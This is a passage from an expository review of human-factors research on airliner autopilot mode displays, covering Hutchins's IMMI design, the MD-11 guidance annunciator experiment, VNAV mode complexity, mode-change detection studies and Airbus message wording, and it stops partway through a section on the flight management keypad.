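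Boeing's map already had one feature of this kind. Suppose a crew has to lose 12,000 feet before a waypoint 40 nautical miles ahead, at a ground speed of 400 knots. In a DC-10, the pilot works out that 40 miles will take six minutes, so the aircraft must descend at 2,000 feet per minute. On a newer Boeing, the map shows a green arc where the aircraft will reach the altitude set on the panel. The pilot can find the right rate of descent without calculating it, by adjusting the rate until the arc falls just short of the waypoint. Both pilots can also see at a glance whether the descent is still on track.

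There was nothing comparable for modes. A pilot who read VNAV SPD on the annunciator had to look up its targets on two pages of the CDU and then remember whether the automation would use pitch or thrust to meet them. Hutchins was sceptical of the popular remedy, an intelligent assistant that infers what the crew wants, because it would add one more system whose intentions the pilots had to work out.

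### Meta-buttons

Everett Palmer of NASA gave the name "meta-button" to a control that engages a mode without showing what the mode will do. One example is the lateral navigation button, which means roughly "fly the stored route, starting with the active waypoint", though neither the route nor the waypoint appears near it.

Hutchins saw the consequences shortly before a descent. The crew had turned off the route because of other traffic. When the captain pressed the button to rejoin it, the aircraft turned unexpectedly to the right. He went back to heading select, steered towards the route and pressed the button again, with the same result. The aircraft had almost passed the active waypoint, which lay just off the wingtip. The computer moves on to the next waypoint only once the current one is more than 90 degrees from the nose, so the autopilot was still turning steeply towards it. The map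 showed the active waypoint in the same magenta as the route line, which made it harder to find than the white waypoints that were not yet active.

The heading select button has the same weakness. It turns the aircraft to a compass marker, called the heading bug, wherever that marker is set. In a simulator session, a crew took off with the marker lined up with the runway and let lateral navigation fly a turn of nearly 180 degrees. Partway through, a controller asked for a different turn because of traffic. The crew pressed heading select, but the marker was now behind the aircraft and off the map. The aircraft kept turning until they had wound the marker round to the front. A window on the panel showed the selected heading as a number, but few people can say immediately which way to turn the knob when the window reads 130 and the new heading is 320.

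The vertical navigation button that the Peble One crew pressed fits the description too.

Hutchins wanted pilots to see the consequences of a mode as they chose it. On the IMMI, a pilot engaged lateral navigation by touching the active waypoint on the map, and heading select by touching the heading marker. This is slower than pressing a button because the pilot has to find the symbol first, but pilots ought to be checking its position anyway. The team enlarged the active waypoint and gave it a colour that contrasted with the route. They also made the compass arc widen as the heading marker moved away from the nose, which kept the marker in view, and the arc's changing shape gave a further warning.

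This deals more thoroughly with the marker than with the waypoint. A marker behind the aircraft plainly means a long turn. A pilot who touches a waypoint beside the wing has to realise that the aircraft will turn back to it rather than continue to the next one. Hutchins expected pilots to notice this, go to the CDU, make the next waypoint active and only then engage the mode. He is probably right about pilots who have time to look, but touching the waypoint could become as automatic as pressing the button.

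### Killing the capture

Palmer observed a pilot in a simulator try to soften a level-off and cancel it instead, an error researchers call "killing the capture". The action was right when the pilot decided on it, but no longer right by the time the pilot carried it out. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes the sequence in detail. It comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour trips in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

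After an abandoned approach, a crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and been cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the automatic level-off, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that uses pitch to hold airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to capture the 5,000-foot altitude. A tenth of a second later, the captain moved the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with no level-off armed, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed altitude hold. The aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

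The captain's explanation was wrong but reasonable. The level-off had armed, but the word ALT disappears from the annunciator's list of armed modes as soon as the capture begins, so afterwards the display looked much as it would have if nothing had been armed.

*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, another of Hutchins's slides, adds that the pilot had looked at the annunciator before reaching for the wheel. The reading was correct at the time. The new setting was twice the original rate of climb, so it would have made the level-off gentler only if the aircraft was by then climbing faster than that. The accounts do not give its rate of climb then.

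Changing the autopilot's logic to remove one surprise may leave others. Rushby and colleagues modelled both the autopilot and a pilot's simplified idea of it as sets of states, with rules for moving between them. In the pilot's version, a level-off stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or someone cancels it. The real autopilot also has a capture state, in which touching the vertical speed control cancels the level-off. A program that compared the two models through every possible sequence of actions found this mismatch in a fraction of a second. It then found a new surprise in a version of the autopilot modified to remove the first one, and another after a further modification.

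Hutchins put the controls and the mode display in the same place, so that a pilot reaching for a control would be looking at the current mode. This should help when the mode changes a second or two before the pilot acts, but it could not have helped with a gap of a tenth of a second, which is shorter than human reaction time.

Another feature of the IMMI might have done more to keep pilots from cancelling a level-off by accident. Touching the vertical speed wheel brought up a symbol for that mode, and pilots normally engaged a mode by touching its symbol. Hutchins's specification does not make clear whether this applied during a capture. If it did, cancelling the level-off would have taken a second, deliberate action.

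### Reading the display

The map filled the lower half of the IMMI. The new vertical display filled the upper half, with a speed scale on the left, an altitude scale on the right and a side view of the flight path between them. Small symbols beside the scales stood for the modes, and each visible property of a symbol matched one distinction from the analysis of mode names.

| What the pilot needs to know | How the vertical display shows it |
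|---|---|
| Whether pitch or thrust is doing the work | An aeroplane symbol for pitch, an engine symbol for thrust |
| What it is controlling | Beside the speed scale for speed, beside the altitude scale for the vertical path |
| Where the target comes from | Between the scales for the FMS, outside them for the crew |
| The status of the mode | Solid green for engaged, solid white for armed, a blue outline for selectable, solid amber for a mode about to give way |
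| Where the path comes from | A magenta line for the FMS, a green line for the crew's selection |

The interface shows the rule linking pitch and thrust, which the 747-400's panel and annunciator obscure, through the left-right positions of two symbols. When the aeroplane is beside the speed scale, the engine is beside the altitude scale, and if one switches sides, the other does too.

Hutchins gives an example of why a pilot might need to know what pitch is controlling. A controller asks a descending crew to hurry, and the pilot adds thrust. If pitch is holding a path, the aircraft flies down the same slope faster and so loses height more quickly. If pitch is holding a speed, the extra thrust makes the descent shallower, the opposite of what the controller wanted. On the IMMI, the pilot could tell which to expect from the position of the aeroplane symbol.

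The scheme was less consistent in practice. During a climb, the team's specification put most altitude symbols on the inner, FMS side, even if the crew had selected the altitude, because the FMS was controlling the thrust. Once the aircraft captured the altitude, the symbol belonged on the outer side, so the pilot would have seen it jump from "computer" to "crew" although neither the target nor its source had changed.

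Hutchins illustrates the interface with a climb out of San Francisco. On the runway, takeoff mode is engaged and lateral navigation is armed, so the first waypoint appears as a white circle ahead of the aircraft. Lateral navigation engages at 50 feet, and the circle turns green. Later, when the aircraft is level at 10,000 feet, a green aeroplane symbol is beside the altitude scale and a green engine symbol is beside the speed scale. There are no other vertical symbols, and the pilot can't start a climb yet because no higher target altitude is set.

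The controller then clears the aircraft to 23,000 feet, and the pilot turns the altitude knob. A blue line rises up the side view to the new altitude, and three blue aeroplanes appear. The one just inside the speed scale is for a climb at the speed calculated by the FMS (VNAV SPD). The one outside that scale is for a climb at a speed the pilot sets (flight level change), and the one outside the altitude scale is for a climb at a chosen rate. When the pilot touches the VNAV SPD aeroplane, it turns green, the engine symbol moves across to the altitude scale and the altitude line turns green. The magenta path from the FMS continues up to the planned cruising altitude of 33,000 feet, but the green line cuts across it at 23,000, showing that the aircraft will level off there unless the pilot selects a higher altitude.

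The display would have been just as useful with the two altitudes reversed. On another flight Hutchins observed, a controller had cleared the crew to 35,000 feet and the captain had set it in the window, but the FMS still held a planned cruising altitude of 31,000. The captain learned of the mismatch when the aircraft began to level off at 31,000. When the controller asked about it, the captain said they would like to stay there if the ride was smooth. Throughout the climb, the IMMI would have shown the magenta path leveling off 4,000 feet below the selected altitude.

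Altitude restrictions appeared on the side view as "goalposts" above their waypoints, and turned amber if the aircraft was likely to miss them. The other features also trace back to incidents:

| Feature | Incident or error behind it |
|---|---|
| Active waypoint as the control for lateral navigation | Steep turns towards a waypoint beside the wing |
| Heading marker as a control, always in view | Turns towards a marker behind the aircraft |
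| Side view of the path, with restrictions | Level-offs at forgotten restrictions or an outdated cruising altitude |
| Symbols only for modes that the pilot can select | The first officer who pressed an inactive speed button five times |
| A symbol for returning to the FMS's speed | A first officer who pressed VNAV, already engaged, to restore the economy speed, until the captain mimed pushing the speed knob |
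| Amber warning before a protective mode change | Descents in which the autopilot abandons the path to avoid flying too fast |
| Mode selection and mode status on one screen | Killing the capture, and changes missed on the annunciator |

The IMMI's speed scale ran from the stalling speed at the bottom to the maximum speed at the top, and the box with the current speed moved up and down it. A pilot could judge from the corner of an eye whether the aircraft was near either limit, as on an old round dial. The 747-400, the A320 and the MD-11 instead showed a 120-knot window with the current speed fixed in the middle, so the instrument looked much the same whether the aircraft was fast or slow.

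In the NASA simulator, the team put the IMMI on the centre screen, where both pilots could see it. Hutchins considered this an advantage in itself. Captains had complained to Wiener that they could not easily supervise a first officer's typing on the far CDU. They could much more easily see a first officer reach for a waypoint on the centre screen.

### An evaluation without a result

The team first checked whether the IMMI could do everything the existing interface did. They went through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, identified 102 actions and display changes involving the autoflight system, and worked out the equivalent of each on the IMMI. This check, which did not involve pilots using the IMMI, showed that the design was reasonably complete.

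Hutchins then compared the IMMI with the 747-400 in a cognitive walkthrough, in which analysts go through a task step by step and ask what the user would have to know, notice or remember at each point. This led to five kinds of prediction:

1. Some errors would become impossible, such as trying to select a mode that is not available.
2. Unexpected level-offs and similar surprises would become less common, because the vertical path and any conflicting targets would be in view.
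3. Crews rejoining a route would make fewer steep turns towards a waypoint beside them.
4. Pilots would find the automation easier to understand, operate and learn, and would need less training.
5. Pilots would make fewer errors through missing a mode change, because selection and status would be in the same place.

Hutchins admitted that the first prediction was of little theoretical interest. It hardly needs an experiment, because a pilot cannot touch a symbol that is not there. The fourth prediction was the real test of the theory and the hardest to check, since it would require training two groups of pilots and comparing them.

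The team installed the IMMI in the Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. This took a lot of programming, because NASA had documented the simulator's variables poorly and the IMMI had to work with the aircraft manufacturers' proprietary code. Aviation Week's *Aiding Mode Awareness* announced that the evaluation would happen soon. The team planned to have 747-400 airline pilots fly from San Francisco to Los Angeles in both this simulator and a conventional 747-400 simulator. Preliminary tests began in the summer of 1995. That autumn NASA took the simulators out of service, and the grant ended before they were available again, so the team did not complete the comparison.

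The surviving script for the flight contains a series of situations meant to catch the crew out. A controller asks for a small turn just after a large one, when the heading marker may be behind the aircraft. Another clears the crew to climb without restriction while a restriction remains in the FMS. The crew leaves the route because of traffic and is free to rejoin it just as the active waypoint comes abeam. The final cruising altitude is higher than the one the crew has programmed, and a tailwind on the descent pushes the aircraft towards its maximum speed.

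Most of these traps came from the incidents that had shaped the IMMI, so the flight would have been better suited to testing whether the design fixed problems Hutchins already knew about than to finding new ones. But the script also included a short descent from 5,000 to 4,000 feet, in which Hutchins expected pilots to use vertical speed mode and encounter the IMMI's "awkward V/S interface". A late change of runway was likely to cause trouble with either design.

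Even a completed study would have been difficult to interpret. The simulated aircraft weighed 190,000 pounds in one simulator and 620,000 in the other, and the controllers' script needed different starting points for the descent depending on cruising speed. The pilots would also have known the 747-400's panel from daily work but the IMMI only from a briefing, so worse performance with the IMMI might only have reflected lack of practice, though better performance would have been impressive.

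### Clutter, turbulence and later history

Hutchins thought the display looked too busy and that a simpler one would probably be better. Pilots might prefer other symbols for pitch and thrust, or even a different set of underlying concepts. Jim Irving, a United Airlines captain who advised the project, wanted the display to also show the aircraft's energy, its combined store of speed and height.

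Touch input was potentially a more serious problem. The screens of the time could barely distinguish a finger on one symbol from a finger on the next. Hutchins expected the hardware to improve, but a pilot reaching out at arm's length in a bouncing aircraft would still miss. Bracing the other fingers against the frame of the screen improved accuracy considerably, but nobody knew how bad the problem would be in service. Later trials of cockpit touchscreens investigated this directly. Pilots still set target values, such as speed and altitude, with physical knobs around the edge of the screen, so a missed touch would have affected the choice of mode but not the numbers.

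It is not entirely clear whether the comparison with the 747-400 ever took place. Hutchins's page about the project, *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, mentions a "head-to-head comparison" in the Ames simulator, and his 2002 lecture, *What's so Hard about Flying an Airliner?*, lists a slide called "Simulator experiment" directly after the one on the interface. These may refer to the preliminary tests of 1995 or to later work. But Hutchins's final report states that the study was unfinished, the 1999 report describes the IMMI without results from pilots, and no such results are known to have been published since. It is therefore unknown whether the IMMI reduced mode errors.

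According to Hutchins's project page, a 2005 nomination for Aviation Week's Laurels awards noted the IMMI as an early contribution to vertical profile displays, which show the flight path from the side and were by then appearing in airliners. But no airliner is known to use the IMMI's aeroplane and engine symbols to show modes.

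## Clearer words for what the aircraft is doing: the guidance annunciator and later display studies

Hutchins replaced the names of modes with symbols. Feary and colleagues, a team from NASA, Honeywell, Federal Express and Boeing's Douglas division, kept the words on the flight mode annunciator (FMA) but changed what they described. They designed their Guidance Flight Mode Annunciator for the MD-11, a three-engined airliner that Federal Express flew as a freighter. The words on the MD-11's existing annunciator described how the autopilot controlled speed and altitude, while those on the new one named the manoeuvre, such as "climb" or "late descent". Unlike Hutchins, Feary and colleagues were able to finish comparing their design with the existing display.

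### Guidance and control

The new annunciator is based on a distinction between guidance and control. Guidance means comparing the aircraft's position with the flight plan and choosing suitable targets and modes. Control means adjusting pitch, roll and thrust to meet those targets. A pilot who selects flight level change and sets a speed and an altitude handles guidance and leaves control to the autopilot. In vertical navigation (VNAV), which the MD-11 calls PROF, the automation handles both.

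On the Boeing 727 and the DC-10, pilots always handled guidance themselves, so they didn't need a display of it. Later annunciators kept much the same format even though the flight management system (FMS) had taken over the guidance. An earlier Honeywell analysis had identified 289 rules by which the PROF software chose targets and modes, but no display showed which rule was in force or where a target had come from. The MD-11's flight management computer did not normally communicate with the unit that drew the main flight display, so the team had to add a wire to the simulator to make the new annunciator work.

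Pilots could probably learn many of these rules on the job if each produced a distinctive display, but the MD-11's annunciator showed PITCH and IDLE together for more than three different behaviours. A pilot who saw that pair knew that the engines were at idle and that pitch was controlling speed, but not why the computer had selected this combination or what would end it. The pilot needed to know both to predict what the aircraft would do next.

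Feary and colleagues illustrate the problem with two kinds of descent. The FMS calculates the most efficient descent path, and an aircraft can end up above it for different reasons.

| | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | The aircraft has had to stay level beyond the point where it should have started down | The calculated path has turned out to be too steep |
| What the automation is trying to do | Get back to the path as quickly as possible | Hold a steady speed and wait for the path, which gets shallower lower down, to "catch up" |
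| How it does this | Engines at idle, pitch controlling speed | Engines at idle, pitch controlling speed |
| Speed target in the example | 355 knots, about 10 below the maximum | 340 knots, the normal speed for the path |
| Existing annunciator | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 |
| New annunciator | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

On the existing annunciator, the only difference is 15 knots in the speed target, but in a late descent the aircraft speeds up, which may surprise the crew, and it is more likely to miss an altitude restriction further along the route. A crew that recognised the situation could extend the airbrakes or warn the controller. Descent overspeed is an automatic speed protection.

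The new annunciator had eight names for normal operations: climb, climb intermediate level, cruise, descent, early descent, late descent, descent intermediate level and descent overspeed. Some of these mean little to a pilot who has not learned how the FMS plans a descent. The team saw an advantage in this, because an unfamiliar phrase is harder to ignore than PITCH and IDLE.

To make room, the designers removed the words that showed whether pitch or thrust was controlling speed. They reasoned that the name of the behaviour already implied this, but pilots had to remember the connection. Hutchins had made the same information the main feature of his display. A fuller design by Lance Sherry, the Honeywell engineer who led work on the new labels, included the pitch and thrust modes, the source of each target and the next expected behaviour, none of which appeared in the simulator version.

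### One button, six behaviours

Several members of the team later examined the VNAV button in *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2000). They checked a NASA research version of VNAV, which they considered typical of modern airliners, against two design rules: each control should have one effect, and each behaviour should have its own display. VNAV satisfies neither rule in a descent, when pressing the button can start any of six behaviours. The table gives the pitch mode that the Boeing 757 displays for each.

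| What VNAV is doing | Pitch mode on the 757's annunciator |
|---|---|
| Following the calculated path | VNAV PTH |
| Returning to the path from above, after a late start | VNAV SPD |
| Joining the path from below, after an early start | VNAV SPD |
| Holding an altitude | VNAV ALT |
| Leaving the path to protect the aircraft's speed | VNAV SPD |
| Descending in a holding pattern until the pilot ends it | VNAV SPD |

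The autothrottle's label helps distinguish some of these, but not a late descent from an early one. Suppose a controller clears a crew to descend when the aircraft is 20 miles short of the calculated starting point. Pressing the VNAV button will usually produce a gentle descent at a fixed rate until the aircraft meets the path. If the clearance comes 20 miles after that point, the same button will put the engines to idle, possibly raise the target speed, and often bring up a prompt to use the airbrakes.

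The behaviour can also change after the pilot has pressed the button. If the aircraft goes more than about 20 knots above the planned speed, VNAV stops following the path and uses pitch to control speed instead. Cockpit displays generally do not show this threshold. Sherry and colleagues report that a typical VNAV function chooses among 16 possible altitude targets and 26 possible speed targets, and that pilots know only the common ones. In one of the rarer cases, a pilot sets an altitude below the aircraft during a climb, and the aircraft levels off at once.

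VNAV causes less trouble in climb and cruise because it has only one way of flying each. This may help explain why pilots find it hard to learn VNAV by watching it. They see it behave simply for most of the flight and then meet the complicated part when they are busiest. Boeing pilots also pointed out that the VNAV button looks just like the single-function buttons beside it, such as altitude hold. A survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, which Sherry and colleagues quote, found VNAV to be "the most disliked feature of automated cockpit systems".

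They propose several remedies, the most radical of which would separate the two decisions that the button now combines. Pilots would push or pull the knobs on the mode control panel to take each target from the flight plan or set it themselves, and a new button would only capture and follow the descent path. Pilots would use ordinary modes to reach the path, much as they already steer towards the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. This would remove much complicated software, but pilots would have to make sure that the aircraft was converging on the path and notice when the autopilot captured it.

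A milder proposal keeps the button but gives it a small screen showing what pressing it will do. Another gives each VNAV behaviour its own annunciation, using either the autopilot's familiar mode names or names of manoeuvres. Sherry had described a similar annunciation scheme in a 1991 Honeywell invention disclosure. For crews of aircraft already in service, Sherry and colleagues saw training as the only remedy.

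### What MD-11 pilots found surprising

Before testing the new annunciator, Feary and colleagues sent a questionnaire to every Federal Express pilot then flying the MD-11, and 203 (37%) replied. Only 23% of those who replied had flown an aircraft with a computerised cockpit before, and nearly half had come from the 727.

About 98% of the pilots said they always or usually used PROF in the climb, compared with 91% in the descent and 31% on the approach. Sherry and colleagues later cited the same survey as showing that only 20% used it in the descent, but that figure counts only those who answered "always".

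Pilots in the survey reported how often they had personally experienced each of 13 kinds of surprise. Earlier surveys by Wiener and by Sarter and Woods mostly covered whether the automation surprised pilots at all, so this one is more useful to a designer.

| Surprise | Pilots reporting it at least occasionally |
|---|---|
| Slowing down too early | 78% |
| Unexplained altitude error message | 58% |
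| Unpredictable target speeds on approach | 56% |
| Unpredictable target speeds in descent | 47% |
| Failing to meet an altitude restriction in descent | 43% |
| Starting down too early | 14% |
| Unexpected level-off | 6% |

Unexpected level-offs, like those Hutchins saw on flights leaving San Diego, were rare. Most complaints were about speed. Only 8% of pilots thought their training had covered the FMS's speed logic well enough, and one wrote, "What speed logic?" Another described the target speeds on approach as "wrong, but predictable".

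The remedy doesn't entirely match these answers. "Late descent" would explain an unexpectedly high target speed, but none of the eight names refers to slowing down, which was the most common surprise. The annunciator could have shown "descent" throughout, even if the aircraft began to decelerate several thousand feet earlier than the pilot expected.

Opinions of the existing annunciator were mixed. Of the 45 pilots who commented on it and the other symbols, ten said they liked it and nine mentioned problems using it, such as having to look elsewhere for complete information. About 59% said they always used it to find out what the vertical guidance was doing, and another 34% usually did. One pilot added, "If I can remember to look after I select it."

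### Twenty-seven pilots and eight stops

For the experiment, 25 pilots from Federal Express and two from Swissair went to Long Beach, California, to fly an MD-11 simulator without motion or an outside view. Feary and colleagues assigned them at random to three groups of nine:

- The baseline group used the existing annunciator and had no extra training.
- The training group used the existing annunciator after working through a lesson on vertical guidance.
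- The display group took the same lesson, illustrated with the new annunciator, and then flew with it.

The training group took a lesson of up to two hours on a laptop the night before the flight. They learned how to work out the aircraft's behaviour from the existing labels. In the section on late descent, for instance, pilots learned that this behaviour begins when the aircraft is more than 250 feet above the path and works just like an ordinary idle descent with a higher target speed.

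Each pilot then flew from Portland to Seattle, keeping PROF engaged for as long as possible. An experimenter acted as both the other pilot and the controller. The clearances required a level-off during the climb, an early descent and a late one. The experimenter stopped the simulator eight times, leaving the displays on, and asked what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. Pilots marked the behaviour and the source of the speed and altitude targets on a paper form. They also used sliding strips of card to build the annunciation they expected next.

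| Correct answers | Baseline | Training | Training and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Current behaviour | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Source of the next altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The display group did significantly better than the baseline group on all three measures. The training group also scored higher than the baseline group, but never by a statistically significant margin. It is less clear whether the display group beat the training group at predicting the next annunciation, because the report's main text lists a significant difference between them, while the appendix lists one only between the display and baseline groups.

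The percentages for current behaviour are probably too low. Feary and colleagues seem to have divided the scores by eight, although they asked this question at only seven of the stops. Dividing by seven gives about 68%, 79% and 95%, which leaves the order unchanged and slightly widens the gap.

Eight of the nine pilots with the new display correctly identified the late descent, compared with four in the training group and five in the baseline group. With so few pilots, the difference at that single stop was not significant. But the lesson had covered late descent in detail only the night before, and it apparently did little to help pilots recognise one from PITCH and IDLE.

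### How much the display explains

Identifying the current behaviour was easy for the display group because the form used the same names as the new annunciator. Pilots who saw LATE DESCENT on the screen only had to find it on the form, while the other pilots had to translate what they saw into those names. Feary and colleagues acknowledge this. The result therefore shows mainly that pilots could read the label. Being able to do so is useful in a cockpit, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the automation.

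Predicting the next annunciation was a better test, though the scoring still differed between displays. Pilots with the existing annunciator had to choose two mode words, one for speed and one for altitude, while pilots with the new one chose a single name, which counted twice. All the pilots set the speed and altitude values in the same way, and on those two items together the baseline, training and display groups scored about 91%, 94% and 98%. The groups did not differ significantly on either item alone. Much of the gap in the overall scores therefore comes from choosing the mode names, which was simpler with the new display.

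The question about the next altitude target provides the most convincing evidence of the three, because all the pilots answered it on the same form and the annunciator did not display the answer. At the last stop, all nine pilots in the display group got it right, compared with five in the training group and three in the baseline group. Knowing what kind of manoeuvre the aircraft was flying may have helped the display group work out whether the next altitude would come from the clearance or the flight plan.

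No group in the experiment used the new display without the lesson, so the difference between the baseline and display groups reflects both changes. Comparing the training and display groups isolates the effect of the display, but only for pilots who had just studied vertical guidance. An airline would want to know whether the labels made sense without a special lesson, particularly since one of the nine pilots who used them said the words were not intuitive.

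The groups also differed in experience, despite the random assignment. Pilots in the baseline group had flown the MD-11 for an average of 1,672 hours, those in the training group for 1,022 and those in the display group for 604. Feary and colleagues argue that the display might have shown a larger benefit if the groups had been equally experienced. That seems reasonable, since experience ought to help, but newer pilots may have been less attached to the old labels and remembered more from their initial training, so the imbalance could instead have made the benefit look larger.

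Finally, the experiment measured comprehension while the simulator was stopped, which gave pilots time to think. It included one check on their actions in flight. The controller told them not to exceed 250 knots until further notice, although PROF would normally accelerate to 355 knots above 10,000 feet. The experimenters watched whether each pilot complied, but the report does not give the outcome. Those results would have been a small but direct measure of whether pilots who understood the automation better also made fewer errors with it.

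Most of the display group said they would like the new annunciator on the MD-11, but they missed the information about pitch and thrust. One pilot warned that controlling speed with pitch can lead to the tail striking the runway, so crews need to know when the aircraft is doing it. Another felt surer about the phase of flight but "not necessarily" about the avionics. Feary and colleagues thought the missing words would be easy to put back. They also wanted to test the display in flights that mixed PROF with pilot-selected modes, which they expected to be harder to follow.

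### Noticing that the words have changed

Better wording is useful only if pilots look at it. In the survey, 93% of MD-11 pilots said they always or usually used the annunciator, but Boeing's figure that 30 to 40% of changes go undetected suggests they miss more than they realise. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, takes the figure from a 2004 Boeing paper and does not explain how the company measured it. In a 1995 experiment that Rosenkrans also describes, researchers made a simulator change vertical modes without a command from the pilot. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, although the annunciator had displayed every change normally.

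In 2007, a Boeing 737-700 was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The turbulence caused the autopilot to switch from heading select to a mode that did not stop the turn. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, when the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course. The crew had chosen the right mode and had no particular reason to check it again.

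FAA guidance issued with the 2006 rules for new designs recommends drawing attention to a newly engaged mode, for example by boxing or flashing it for about ten seconds. Boeing's displays already had such a box when the company reported its figure, so such highlighting is unlikely to be enough. Airbus added a triple click for some uncommon automatic changes, but a sound for every change would soon become a nuisance.

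Researchers at Cranfield University in England tried putting the cue where pilots were already looking. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) drew a green border around the speed, altitude or heading on a Boeing 777's main display whenever the automation was controlling it. On the existing display, a pilot may have to read the autothrottle's mode, the pitch mode and the autopilot's status to find out what is controlling the speed. With the border, a quick look at the speed should show whether the automation is controlling it.

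Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience watched recordings of an approach to London's Gatwick Airport on a desktop flight simulator. The researchers had added the green borders to one version with video editing software. Participants had to call out each mode change and, as an extra task, every change of 10 knots or 100 feet. They reported an average of 3.5 mode changes with the normal display and 4.8 with the borders. With the borders, they also rated the task as less mentally demanding, at 51 out of 100 instead of 58, and their individual glances were shorter.

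The improvement is substantial, but the participants knew to look for mode changes and had no aircraft to fly. Li and colleagues deliberately tested only whether people noticed a change in the text, not whether they understood it. They also warn that a conspicuous border could draw attention away from other information. The approach suits cases like the 737's, where the disappearance of the border around the heading might have alerted the crew. It would have helped the crews leaving San Diego less, because a border around the current speed or altitude cannot show that a stored restriction is about to stop the climb.

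The paper also cites an eye-tracking study by Björklund and colleagues, in which crews never visually checked almost 40% of mode changes. This is close to Boeing's figure, though it measures something different. Pilots who have just pressed a button may know which mode is active without looking, and they may also look without taking in the words.

### Airbus's tests of fuller wording

Airbus has studied whether cockpit messages would be easier to understand if they looked more like ordinary English. Its existing messages are heavily abbreviated, partly because early cockpit screens had little room. They leave out small words and separate the parts with dots, as in "Engine 1.....Off". Pilots learn to read this as an instruction, but it could equally mean that the engine is already off. The wording "Turn off Engine 1" avoids this ambiguity.

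Jahchan, Condamines and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a More Natural Controlled Language in Future Airbus Cockpits*, tested the two styles on 72 people. They chose a general group instead of pilots so that familiarity with the existing style would not affect the results. Participants read a message about an everyday subject, such as a free parking space, and decided whether a picture matched it. The median response time was 1,944 milliseconds with natural wording and 2,030 with coded wording, although the natural messages were longer and stayed on the screen for the same time. The number of errors did not differ significantly.

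The saving was small, less than a tenth of a second, and it largely disappeared when another 29 people had longer to read. Jahchan (2019), in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Improve Human Comprehension?*, a doctoral thesis for Airbus, reports a third experiment that was closer to cockpit work. In it, 140 people, 37 of whom had some flying experience, had either 4 or 12 seconds to respond to messages on a touchscreen with made-up aircraft controls.

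| | Coded wording | Natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 4-second limit | 70% | 85% |
| Average response time, 4-second limit | 2.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Accuracy, 12-second limit | 92% | 93% |
| Average response time, 12-second limit | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant, but only the first was large. Under the shorter limit, people gave 307 wrong answers and failed to answer in time 706 times with the coded messages, compared with 114 and 403 with the natural ones. With more time, people took longer over the natural messages, probably because there was more to read, and gained very little accuracy.

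The coded format also worked better for statements than for instructions, although Airbus uses it for instructions. Jahchan found that people who knew the existing format well tended to prefer it, but they too performed better with the natural wording. An airline or manufacturer that relied on experienced crews' preferences might therefore keep the less effective format.

These experiments tested messages about aircraft systems and actions for the crew, not autopilot modes, and few of the participants were professional pilots. A mode label also has room for only two or three words, so it cannot be a full sentence. Still, the results suggest that shortening a message can make it slower to understand under pressure, because the reader has to supply what the designer left out. MD-11 pilots had to do something similar to work out from PITCH and IDLE on the annunciator that they were late starting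 down.

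## Redesigning the keypad and screen of the flight management system

Pilots do most of their typing on the control display unit (CDU). By the early 2000s several manufacturers had committed to replacing its text pages with graphical displays. Some researchers doubted that this would help much if the flight management system (FMS) behind the new screen gained no new functions.

### Pages, line keys and a scratchpad

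The version of the CDU on Boeing's 747-400 has a monochrome screen with 14 lines of 24 characters. A column of keys on each side lines up with the fields on the screen, and below are function keys and a full set of letters and numbers. A pilot changes the route in four steps:

1. Press a function key to open a page, and turn to a later page if necessary.
2. Type the entry, which appears in the scratchpad, a typing buffer at the bottom of the screen.
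3. Press the line key beside the field where the entry belongs.
4. Check the result and press EXEC to put it into effect.

Some function keys on the Boeing 777 name a task, such as HOLD, while others name a set of stored data. RTE shows the route as a series of airways and published procedures, and LEGS shows the same route as a list of waypoints. A pilot who wants to change the route has to know which of these two views allows that change.

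The short lines can also hide information. If a pilot creates a waypoint 50 miles from the Denver radio beacon on a bearing of 123 degrees, the screen lists it as DEN01, without the bearing or the distance.

Pilots who know the CDU well have fewer complaints. *Evaluation of a touch-based navigation display for lateral weather avoidance* (van Zon, 2017), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, cites two KLM captains who said they could carry out procedures quickly and without errors once they had learned the commands. The Boeing 787 has a digital copy of the CDU that looks and works much the same.

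### Recasting a clearance for the computer

In *When Does the MCDU Interface Work Well?*, Sherry, Polson and colleagues tried to explain why some tasks on the MCDU (another name for the CDU) are easy and others hard. They concluded that pilots had trouble because they had to restate their task in terms the computer could handle and remember pages and formats without prompts from the screen, not because of the unit's physical size or layout.

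The analysis divides a task into four stages:

- **Reformulate:** work out how to use the automation for the task.
- **Access:** find the right page, panel or display.
- **Format:** put the data into the form the computer accepts.
- **Insert:** enter the data in the right place.

At each stage the pilot either recognises the next action from a label or prompt, or recalls it from memory. Recognition is quicker and more reliable, especially for rare tasks.

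A controller might tell a Boeing 777 crew to offset their route six miles to the right, flying parallel to the planned route to avoid a storm or other traffic.

| Stage | What the pilot does | What the unit prompts | What the pilot has to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformulate | Decides to use the FMS's offset function | Nothing | The function exists and belongs to the route, not its legs; it does not work on some parts of the route, such as published arrivals |
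| Access | Presses RTE | The label matches the controller's word "route" | Nothing |
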